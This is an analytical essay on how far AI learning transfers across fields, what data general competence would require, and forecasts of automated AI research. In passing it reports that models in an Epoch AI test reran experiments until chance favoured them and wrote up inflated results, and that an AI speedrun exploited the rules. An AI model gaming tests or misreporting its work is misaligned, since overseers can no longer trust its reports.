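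But the models' pretraining surely included plenty of algebra, so a gain may only mean that RL drew out abilities they already had. The models may also have learned the answer format, which can raise scores in every field without improving skill in any of them. In these experiments, a correctly formatted answer earned 0.2 and a correct one 1.0, and rewards jumped at the start of training as models learned the format.

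Tasks written after a model was trained avoid word-for-word leaks, although a new task can still closely resemble an old one. They also stop being new once later models are trained. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Before the write-up was finished, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation, so its higher score probably reflected memory more than invention. Keeping questions private helps, but a developer still receives them whenever someone tests a model on its servers.

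Researchers can also change the rules of a familiar task to catch models that have memorised the usual answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. People do this too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. A failure on an altered puzzle can therefore come from careless reading rather than a missing skill.

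Researchers can also compare a model's scores with how often similar material appears in its training data, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia. If the model does well only where it has seen many examples, little of its learning is carrying over. But common topics may also be easier, and a search for matching words will miss a page that teaches the same skill in different words. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models.

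Any of these methods can also fail because the test itself is poor. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one and found three flawed, but too little information had been published about the other four to judge them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### What RL on mathematics and code does for other fields

RL experiments offer some of the cleanest evidence, because researchers control at least that stage of training. Several used mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, to solve mathematics problems with the help of code, then tested it on physics, biology, business and philosophy. The model improved in these fields too. It also used its tools more and wrote shorter answers, as it did in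 mathematics. The training can't have taught the model any biology, so it must have taught a way of working that carried over. A developer may need to teach such a habit only once, but the model still has to learn biology from other data.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained separate specialist models in mathematics, code, database queries and general questions, and tested each on the other three fields. It reports calculated guarantees about performance on new examples, called bounds, rather than raw scores. Nine of the 12 combinations improved on the original model. Training on mathematics helped the other fields most, raising the bound for general questions by 25.9 points. Mathematics also gained the least from training on other fields, and training on database queries lowered its bound by 4 points.

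*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found a different result for one of these combinations. Training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding. The effect of code training depended on the starting model. It improved most other abilities of a model already trained to follow instructions. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, could get worse, partly because it learned a rigid output format and the grader then had trouble extracting its answers to other questions. Some of the loss was therefore in the measurement rather than the skill, the reverse of the early gains in *REASONING GYM*.

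Transfer can also occur when models remain poor at the skill they practised. Models that practised games in *REASONING GYM* still did poorly at games, but improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a group of tasks labelled cognition. The paper attributes these gains to games teaching models to satisfy several constraints at once.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which covered six fields, is the most useful of these experiments for estimating data needs. Models improved substantially at mathematics, code and science when trained on other fields, but improved at logic, simulation and work with tables mainly when trained on them directly. The paper attributes this to pretraining data, which contains much more of the first three. If that is right, practice in one field can bring out knowledge of another only if the model already has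 it, so it would help little with skills such as building maintenance, about which little has been written.

Training on other fields clearly helped with the easier mathematics and coding tests but helped much less with the harder ones, such as the AIME competition problems. Mixing all six fields worked at least as well as training on one at a time, so a developer loses little by training broadly.

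Transfer between neighbouring skills can be much stronger. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Their accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 13% to 65%, although the training included no problems from that test. On the original task, success in real analysis doubled from 23% to 46%, although only 6.7% of the RL examples came from that branch. But this is all mathematics, and a model that starts at 13% could improve a lot just by learning to work through a problem in order.

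These experiments provide little evidence about whether practising mathematics makes a model better at negotiating or calming a patient. They mostly tested fields where a program can check the answers, which it can't do for those two skills. The robot results with human video don't provide that evidence either, since they mainly show learning carrying over from one body to another rather than between skills.

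### Scores across many occupations

Tests of professional work cover many more fields, but the researchers don't control how the models were trained. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the professional tasks that OpenAI commissioned, which take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

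Some of the shortfall came from GPT-5 not using a skill it already had, rather than from missing data. It lost mainly because of formatting errors, so the team gave it a general prompt to check its work. The share of runs in which it looked at its own output files rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on private software, extensive tacit knowledge or talking to people. Those are some of the skills with the least data, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that learning had carried over to them.

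*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, MIT, 2026) is the broadest study. The project has over 20,000 examples based on more than 10,000 O*NET tasks, and people with experience of each job grade the answers of more than 40 models. Preliminary results use 17,000 evaluations of over 3,000 tasks. An answer counts as a success if a manager would accept it without edits as at least minimally sufficient. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

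Longer tasks were only slightly harder. In the fitted formula, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.31. Starting from a 60% success rate, that gives

ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) − 0.31 ≈ 0.095

which corresponds to 52%. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, as opposed to a wave that suddenly sweeps over a few tasks.

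Success rates ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, even though law has an enormous literature and repair work has little. This ranking is weak evidence about either data or transfer, because the study excluded tasks where a language model would save less than 10% of the time. The remaining repair tasks were therefore ones that text can help with, such as (presumably) writing up an inspection, and not the repairs themselves. Lawyers may also be stricter graders.

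The Remote Labor Index is harder because each test is a complete freelance project. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production, and take professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The scores below come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, for dates up to July 2026, and from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) for later dates.

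| Date | System | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

On the full set of 240 projects, the best score rose from 6 accepted projects to about 99 in 13 months.

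### How much of the gain is transfer

Part of the rise came from better test conditions rather than new training data. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, added a second agent that opened the finished files, checked them against the client's brief and sent them back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models.

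The scoring also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because one serious flaw can get a whole project rejected. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client accepts it only if all ten are right. If the parts are independent, a 2.5% acceptance rate means the model gets each part right about 69% of the time, because 0.69<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.025. A 41.3% acceptance rate requires getting each part right about 92% of the time. A general improvement in care and accuracy could therefore raise the score sixteenfold, even if no developer had collected data on animation or audio.

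But developers had good reason to collect it. The index had been public for a year and named its fields, and suppliers were already selling practice environments for common software. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes how, once models could make progress on an earlier mathematics benchmark, laboratories quickly added similar material to their training data. Nobody has published how much of Fable 5.2's training resembled the index's projects, so we can't tell how much of its score came from transfer and how much from new data.

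Tests that developers haven't seen are more informative. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The best two models averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. Developers are unlikely to have trained models on these particular tasks, so much of this performance must have come from more general training. However, developers have certainly trained models to write articles and make charts.

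A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard expected of an Epoch AI employee, even though the six included the top two on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Leading on many benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do the work of an ordinary office to that office's standard.

### Where abilities remain uneven

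*Humanity's First Exam* shows that even the leading models perform unevenly. Its 544 questions form 136 groups, each with one question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer one question correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four in a group correctly on four tries each.

| Model | One answer correct | All 16 answers correct |
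|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 right 0.978<sup>16</sup>, or 70%, of the time. The actual figure of 92.4% means its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong.

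These questions usually aren't part of a larger skill that the model lacks. Each of the best 12 models had trouble with only one of the four variants in 61% to 85% of the groups where it made any error. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the models rarely missed the other three. A lack of data on spatial reasoning wouldn't explain that, since it should affect all four.

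The kinds of error are easier to connect to training data. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Thinking for longer raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent score on mathematics and symbol-handling from 55% to 97.5%, but its score on vision only from 67% to 70%. People, by contrast, found the visual questions easiest. Web captions seldom include how many mugs are steaming or exactly where an arrow points, so a shortage of suitable examples is a plausible cause, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test it. They also chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the exam shows which simple things models get wrong, but not how often they fail at such things in general.

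Epoch AI's test found a different weakness, which is that models struggled to invent a new method even in a subject with plenty of data. Owen and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and no internet access, to develop a new way of improving a trained model. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after correcting for slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable's method gave no improvement.

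Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both must have been trained on a huge amount of machine learning research, so training on a field's research evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can add to that field. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the original paper, the model couldn't match the paper's result, so inventing the method wasn't the only obstacle.

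One method and two models are too little evidence to conclude much about invention. In another test, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable found a way to train a small image classifier in 1.828 seconds, beating the previous record of 1.98. People had to regrade its work to remove improvements that exploited the rules. AI-written proofs of open mathematical problems go much further beyond the existing record. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the progress has come on tasks where success is easy to verify. Easy verification can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's test also had a numerical target. Taking 0.15 seconds off a record may be a smaller step than inventing a new training method.

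### General ability or data for each task

Scores in different fields might rise together because models are getting better at something general, such as reasoning or following instructions, or because developers are buying data for all of those fields at once.

Wan and colleagues found evidence for both general ability and job-specific skill. They compared ten models on 20 work activities with many public chatbot requests and 20 without. The models ranked in nearly the same order in both sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). In a larger set of tests based on real requests, one model had a clear lead in 37 activities, and in 35 of those it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both results are what one would expect if ability is general. But their tests for particular occupations predicted GDPval scores in those occupations better than generic benchmarks did,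 so ability must also be partly specific to each job.

Rankings can't show whether learning carries over. A developer with more money can buy more data for every field, and its model would then lead in all of them even if nothing carried over. Likewise, the steady rise that Mertens and colleagues found could come from one general improvement or from hundreds of separate ones.

The RL experiments are better evidence because researchers deliberately changed the training, and they suggest that learning carries over only in part. Practising games improved algebra, which wouldn't have happened if every skill needed its own data. But logic and tables gained less from outside training than mathematics did, so ability isn't fully general either. The evidence doesn't support putting a number on how much carries over, but habits such as using tools and checking work seem to carry over widely, while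 knowledge and perception depend much more on data from the field itself.

A larger experiment of the same kind could separate the two readings:

1. Choose 40 occupations, half with a lot of public text and half with little.
2. Pick ten from each half at random, and build demonstrations and RL environments for those 20 only.
3. Train one copy of a model on this data and a second copy, with the same amount of compute, on material unrelated to any of the 40.
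4. Test both copies on private tasks that professionals write after the training ends.

Suppose the first copy beats the second by 30 points in the occupations it trained on. If it also leads by 24 points in the other 20 occupations, then 80% of the gain carried over, and the general reading is mostly right. If it leads by only 3 points, 10% carried over, and developers will have to supply data for nearly every job. Among those 20, the results for occupations with little text matter most, because they resemble the jobs nobody is likely to build environments for.

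Using the earlier estimate of $1.32 million to build and train on one accounting environment, 20 such environments would cost about $26 million. A large developer could afford that, but none has published such a test. More cheaply, developers could disclose which occupations they bought data for, so that outsiders could compare the gains. That would be weaker evidence, since developers probably buy data where they already expect models to improve.

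## Estimating what general competence would take

Nobody has priced the data for everything people do, but Forethought's example of 1,000 people in each job recording their work for four months can serve as a starting point. At 40 hours a week, each person would record about 693 hours, so one occupation would produce

1,000 × 693 ≈ 700,000 hours

or 333 years of full-time work. Recording all 1,016 of O*NET's occupations would take about 700 million hours.

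### The size and price of the recordings

Most existing collections are far smaller than that. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* reports that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous effort at five minutes each. It also estimates that spending as much compute on RL as leading developers spend on pretraining would require tasks worth about 10,000 years of human effort.

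| Collection or estimate | Hours | 700 million hours is |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot data for GR00T 2 | 23,500 | 30,000 times as much |
| DeepSeek-R1's mathematics problems | 50,000 | 14,000 times as much |
| NVIDIA's Human-1M | 1 million | 700 times as much |
| JD.com's plan | 10 million | 70 times as much |
| RL at the scale of pretraining | 88 million | 8 times as much |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years | 876 million | 0.8 times as much |

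People have produced a record of this size before. Mechanize estimates that writing GPT-3's training text took tens of thousands of years of human effort, and 700 million hours is about 80,000 years without a break. But people wrote that text for their own reasons, and no AI developer had to pay them.

The computing looks manageable. At one image per second and 256 tokens per image, the recordings would come to about 650 trillion tokens, or 18 times Qwen3's training set. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters on them once would take

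6 × 49 billion × 650 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

which is within the range of outside estimates for the largest training runs by late 2025. Delicate handwork would need more images per second, and ten times as many images would take ten times the compute.

The price depends mostly on whether the developer pays for people's time or only for permission to record work they would do anyway. The lowest rate below is for the simple labelling that Besiroglu and colleagues say developers used to buy for a few dollars an hour. The other rates come from the earlier sections on office and physical work. The columns show how the price changes if a learner needs a hundredth of the data in Forethought's example, or 100 times as much.

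| Cost per hour | 7 million hours | 700 million hours | 70 billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3, simple labelling | $21 million | $2.1 billion | $210 billion |
| $6, a bonus of about $1,000 a month | $42 million | $4.2 billion | $420 billion |
| $100, filming and processing video | $700 million | $70 billion | $7 trillion |
| $150, former investment bankers | $1.1 billion | $105 billion | $10.5 trillion |

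Forethought's recordings are meant for a future learner that needs no more data than a person, for which 333 years per job is generous. Seven million hours in total is about 7,000 per occupation, or three and a half years of full-time work, which is roughly the length of an apprenticeship. If a person needs that much, the middle column suits a learner that needs 100 times as much, and the right-hand column suits one that needs 10,000 times as much. Today's methods would fall between the two if they need a few thousand times as much data as a person, as they do for text. However, GR00T 2 learned short new tasks from five demonstrations, so a model may need much less data for a skill close to ones it already has.

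At the high end, the supply of workers is a problem as well as money. Recording seventy billion hours would take about 100 million people, well over half of the US workforce, four months. An occupation with only 500 workers would take 67 years to record. At 700,000 hours per job, those 500 workers would need about eight months.

Transfer would reduce all of these totals. By the toy formula from the first section, if learning one job removed 90% of the hours needed for every other job, the total would fall from 700 million hours to about 72 million. At 99%, it would be about 8 million.

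A smaller collection would also miss rare events. Suppose each nurse meets a certain emergency once in ten years, or about once in 20,800 working hours. It should appear about 34 times in 700,000 hours of recordings, but would have only a 29% chance of appearing at all in 7,000 hours. And if everyone recorded the same four months, the data might include no harvest or annual audit. O*NET also leaves out unpaid skills, so even a complete set of recordings would fall somewhat short of general competence.

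### Buying data one skill at a time

One option is to accept that models learn inefficiently and keep buying data. Patel's June essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, explains why this can make financial sense. Nobody would train a developer who had to read every public program on GitHub to become competent. Even once trained, that person could work on only one project at a time, whereas a trained model can serve billions of sessions. Spread over 100 billion sessions, $70 billion of recordings would cost 70 cents per session.

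Patel thinks this works for common office tasks but is less sure about jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. Patel counts software engineering among those jobs, and in June was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was at the time.

Mechanize built its business on this approach. At its launch, it said it would build virtual workplaces to enable the full automation of the economy, betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour rather than from brilliant AI scientists. To show how much the data matters, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero had more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program.

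According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Mechanize founder Barnett thought automating every computer-based job would take 10 to 20 years, and his co-founders Besiroglu and Erdil thought 20 to 30. Their knowledge became valuable much sooner. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reported in August that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million per employee. In September, Google completed a deal to hire the company's staff, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). But Google wanted to improve its models' programming, so the reported price is weak evidence of what environments for nursing or farming would be worth.

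Competitors could make it harder to recover the cost of the data. Patel's June essay cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and suggests that this is because developers can train on the outputs of a rival's model. If so, a company that pays hundreds of experts to teach its model a skill may have only a few months before others can offer the same skill. That could still be long enough to recover the cost for accounting, but probably not for an occupation with a few thousand workers.

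A better learner could also make the purchases obsolete. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found it odd that people who expected a human-like learner soon were also enthusiastic about training models on one set of checkable tasks after another. But these views are compatible if developers are unsure when such a learner will arrive, because they can earn money from today's methods while they look for it.

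### Automating AI research first

Forethought expects developers to solve the efficiency problem before they collect data on most jobs. Ordinary progress would continue until AI matches people at AI research, meaning that a company would get about as much done with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. AI would then improve its own software very quickly inside a data centre, in what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. It would learn thousands of particular jobs only after that, when the 1,000 people per job would make their recordings.

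The plan depends on the explosion producing a learner that needs no more real-world data than a person. Forethought isn't sure that better algorithms for training from scratch would be enough. It is more confident in improved in-context learning, in which a model would build new internal representations as it works instead of relying on a list of words. AI could also generate many practice examples from a little real data, or search for an entirely different approach to learning.

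To find a learner that works widely, developers would repeat a simple procedure:

1. Develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics.
2. Test how quickly it learns very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government IT systems, along with a few physical tasks.
3. Revise the method and repeat until it does well on the tasks it wasn't developed on.

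Forethought expects shortages to slow the explosion but not stop it. AI would have to master new techniques that no person has written about, and produce data better than anything people can supply. Suppose four successive improvements would otherwise take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. If these difficulties make each one take 50% longer, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The total rises from 15 months to 22.5, but each step is still faster than the one before. The argument assumes that the slowdown stays at 50%. If checking the data became harder at every stage, so that the steps took 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 times as long, each would take 12 months and progress wouldn't accelerate.

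Forethought is more worried about the period before the explosion. There is plenty of data on coding but much less on judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. If practice on one research task doesn't help much with others, developers might have to record researchers' screens and build environments for most parts of the job. They may have to buy data skill by skill for this occupation before they can stop doing so for others. Forethought guesses that within a year after the explosion, AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries.

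### Learning through wide deployment

Reed thinks that superintelligence is possible but will come from deploying AI throughout the economy. For many skills the necessary data doesn't exist yet, because it appears only when someone acts and other people respond. Reed therefore expects the next phase to be "a grind of deployment, customer discovery, and real-world data collection". If Reed is right, governments that focus on what AI companies do inside their laboratories may miss where progress happens.

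Reed calls the alternative a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. A laboratory cut off from the world would use benchmarks to improve its AI, which would seem to be approaching superintelligence while mainly getting better at benchmarks.

In a footnote, Reed considers a developer that builds its own factories and hires workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. This is close to Forethought's recordings, except that the developer also owns the business. Reed thinks it would still be slow and expensive. In the same footnote, Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the point that jobs change as companies adopt AI, so earlier recordings may not show the work that remains. For example, once AI matches all the ordinary invoices, clerks spend their time on the disputed ones.

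Deployment could produce experience quickly. A million agents working around the clock would log 700 million hours in 29 days, though only of computer work, and customers would have to let the developer learn from it. The later hours might also be less useful. A comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes Patel as expecting the first 1,000 AI consultants to each learn a great deal, but the next 1,000 to learn less. How fast the benefit falls depends on how many rare problems a job has. A thousand agents would take about four days to meet a problem that comes up once in 100,000 hours, so a million agents would be useful mainly for problems much rarer than that, or for jobs where every customer is different.

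### How well the arguments hold up

Forethought's main argument is that learning algorithms carry over between fields even though trained networks often don't. Besides AlphaZero, it cites the Transformer, which researchers designed for language and later used for images, sound and robot control. Patel (2026) adds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and that the same methods now help in many fields.

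These examples are good evidence that an algorithm can work in a new field, but the algorithms usually had plenty of data there. Forethought's argument also requires their data efficiency to carry over, which is less certain because an algorithm can be efficient in one field by relying on assumptions that are false in another. For instance, AlphaZero plans ahead using the exact rules of the game, and a restaurant has no such rules. The famous examples are also a biased sample, since methods that worked in only one field attracted less attention.

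People are stronger evidence, because the human brain can learn both hunting and string theory from modest amounts of data. Reed replies that evolution shaped the brain through a varied set of real problems. Forethought answers that evolution never selected for skill at string theory, whereas developers can measure transfer and select for it. A widely useful learner therefore seems achievable, but these examples don't show whether it would need 7,000 or 700,000 hours per job.

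Reed is right that efficiency can't help when there is no relevant data, but the argument covers only the data that developers hold now. Forethought plans to collect more after the explosion, and 1,000 people with cameras would provide a lot. Which data is relevant also depends on the learner, because a better one might learn something about selling software from records of selling insurance. Once there is some relevant data, efficiency makes an enormous difference, as the cost table shows.

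The argument is stronger against the idea that AI could master every skill inside the data centre. Reed doubts that a future Claude could design a better military drone without hearing from soldiers and seeing its first prototypes crash. A better learner would need fewer crashes, but someone would still have to build and fly the prototypes. For such skills, Reed and Forethought mainly disagree about how long the real-world phase would take.

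Reed also argues that an isolated laboratory couldn't tell whether its general learner was improving. In reply to a similar objection, Patel lists measures that don't depend on any one method: the loss on text held back from training, how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

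Average loss is a weak test because a model could gain or lose thousands of rare skills without visibly changing it (see the section on how much data a skill requires). The relativity test may be unfair, since important clues such as the oddity in Mercury's orbit were discovered only in the 19th century. The unseen game is much more useful because it measures learning itself, and a laboratory can use thousands of different games.

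Even a good test becomes less reliable if researchers keep using it to choose between algorithms. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 equally good algorithms on held-out tasks, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. In Epoch AI's experiment, models reran nearly identical training until one run scored better by chance, so automated researchers might well make this mistake on a large scale. Testing the chosen algorithm on a fresh set of tasks, used only once, would reveal the error.

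A laboratory can therefore measure whether its learner is getting better at unfamiliar digital work. It can't be sure that the improvement extends to calming patients or running restaurants until it tests the learner on those tasks. But Forethought's procedure includes some real-world tasks, and AI companies already have customers, so most developers will be less isolated than the one in Reed's argument.

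### What forecasters assume about data

Forecasts from November 2026 differ by more than a decade, partly because forecasters disagree about whether AI research can make up for missing data. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away earlier in the year. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

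Progress in mathematics was a major reason. About a month before the essay, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has been much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions, but thinks this gap matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models. Epoch AI found that two models couldn't invent a training method as good as a recent human one, which is evidence against his view, though stronger models have come out since.

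Patel used to think that training data for each skill required hundreds of experts, but has moved towards Forethought's position. Patel still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't replace a video editor, but expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The argument is that machine learning researchers made most past improvements in training data themselves, by filtering text and generating more, without being experts in other fields. However, the study behind this claim covered only pretraining, and developers pay experts mostly for later stages.

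Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest influence on the new forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2<sup>0.8</sup>.

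The update extends several trends, including those in AI's research judgement and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles. None of its methods seems to have a separate input for data on particular jobs. Earlier versions of the AI Futures Project model used the length of the coding tasks AI could complete and the effective compute that took, so a shortage of data would presumably appear only as slower progress. If the superhuman researcher arrived in mid-2027, the better-than-experts forecast would leave six months to find a better learner and gather whatever job data it needed, and Forethought's recordings alone would take four months.

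Two forecasters discussed the question in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion in which AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at over 50%. He expects AI's need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at 10–20%. He doubts there is enough evidence that AI could improve itself that much with a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data.

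Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. When Mechanize was new, he expected automating computer-based jobs to take 20 to 30 years. The 2040 date is sooner, but it still leaves companies well over a decade to build environments, deploy AI and collect data. Even in his longer forecast, Erdil therefore doesn't treat missing data as a permanent obstacle.

### Observations that would favour each approach

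Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Either result would be more informative if developers also reported how much practice it took. Suppose a person needs 30 hours to finish a new game. If an AI with no earlier training on that game also finished it in 30 hours of play, that would be strong evidence for Forethought's approach. If the AI needed 30,000 hours, the result would show only that developers can train this skill too, given enough practice.

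Developers' spending would also help show whether a human-like learner is close. If it were, developers should start buying fewer expert examples for each new skill while their models continued to improve. If they keep paying for data in each field separately, and models improve little in fields where they haven't paid, buying data skill by skill will remain the main method. The 40-occupation experiment proposed in the previous section would test this directly.

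The best test of Reed's view would compare two copies of one model, trained with the same amount of compute. One would train only in simulated offices, while the other would also learn from work for real customers. Both would then work for new customers, who would judge the results. Reed would be right if the first copy's simulator scores kept rising but customers accepted no more of its work, while the second copy kept improving. If both copies did equally well, simulations would be enough for that kind of job.
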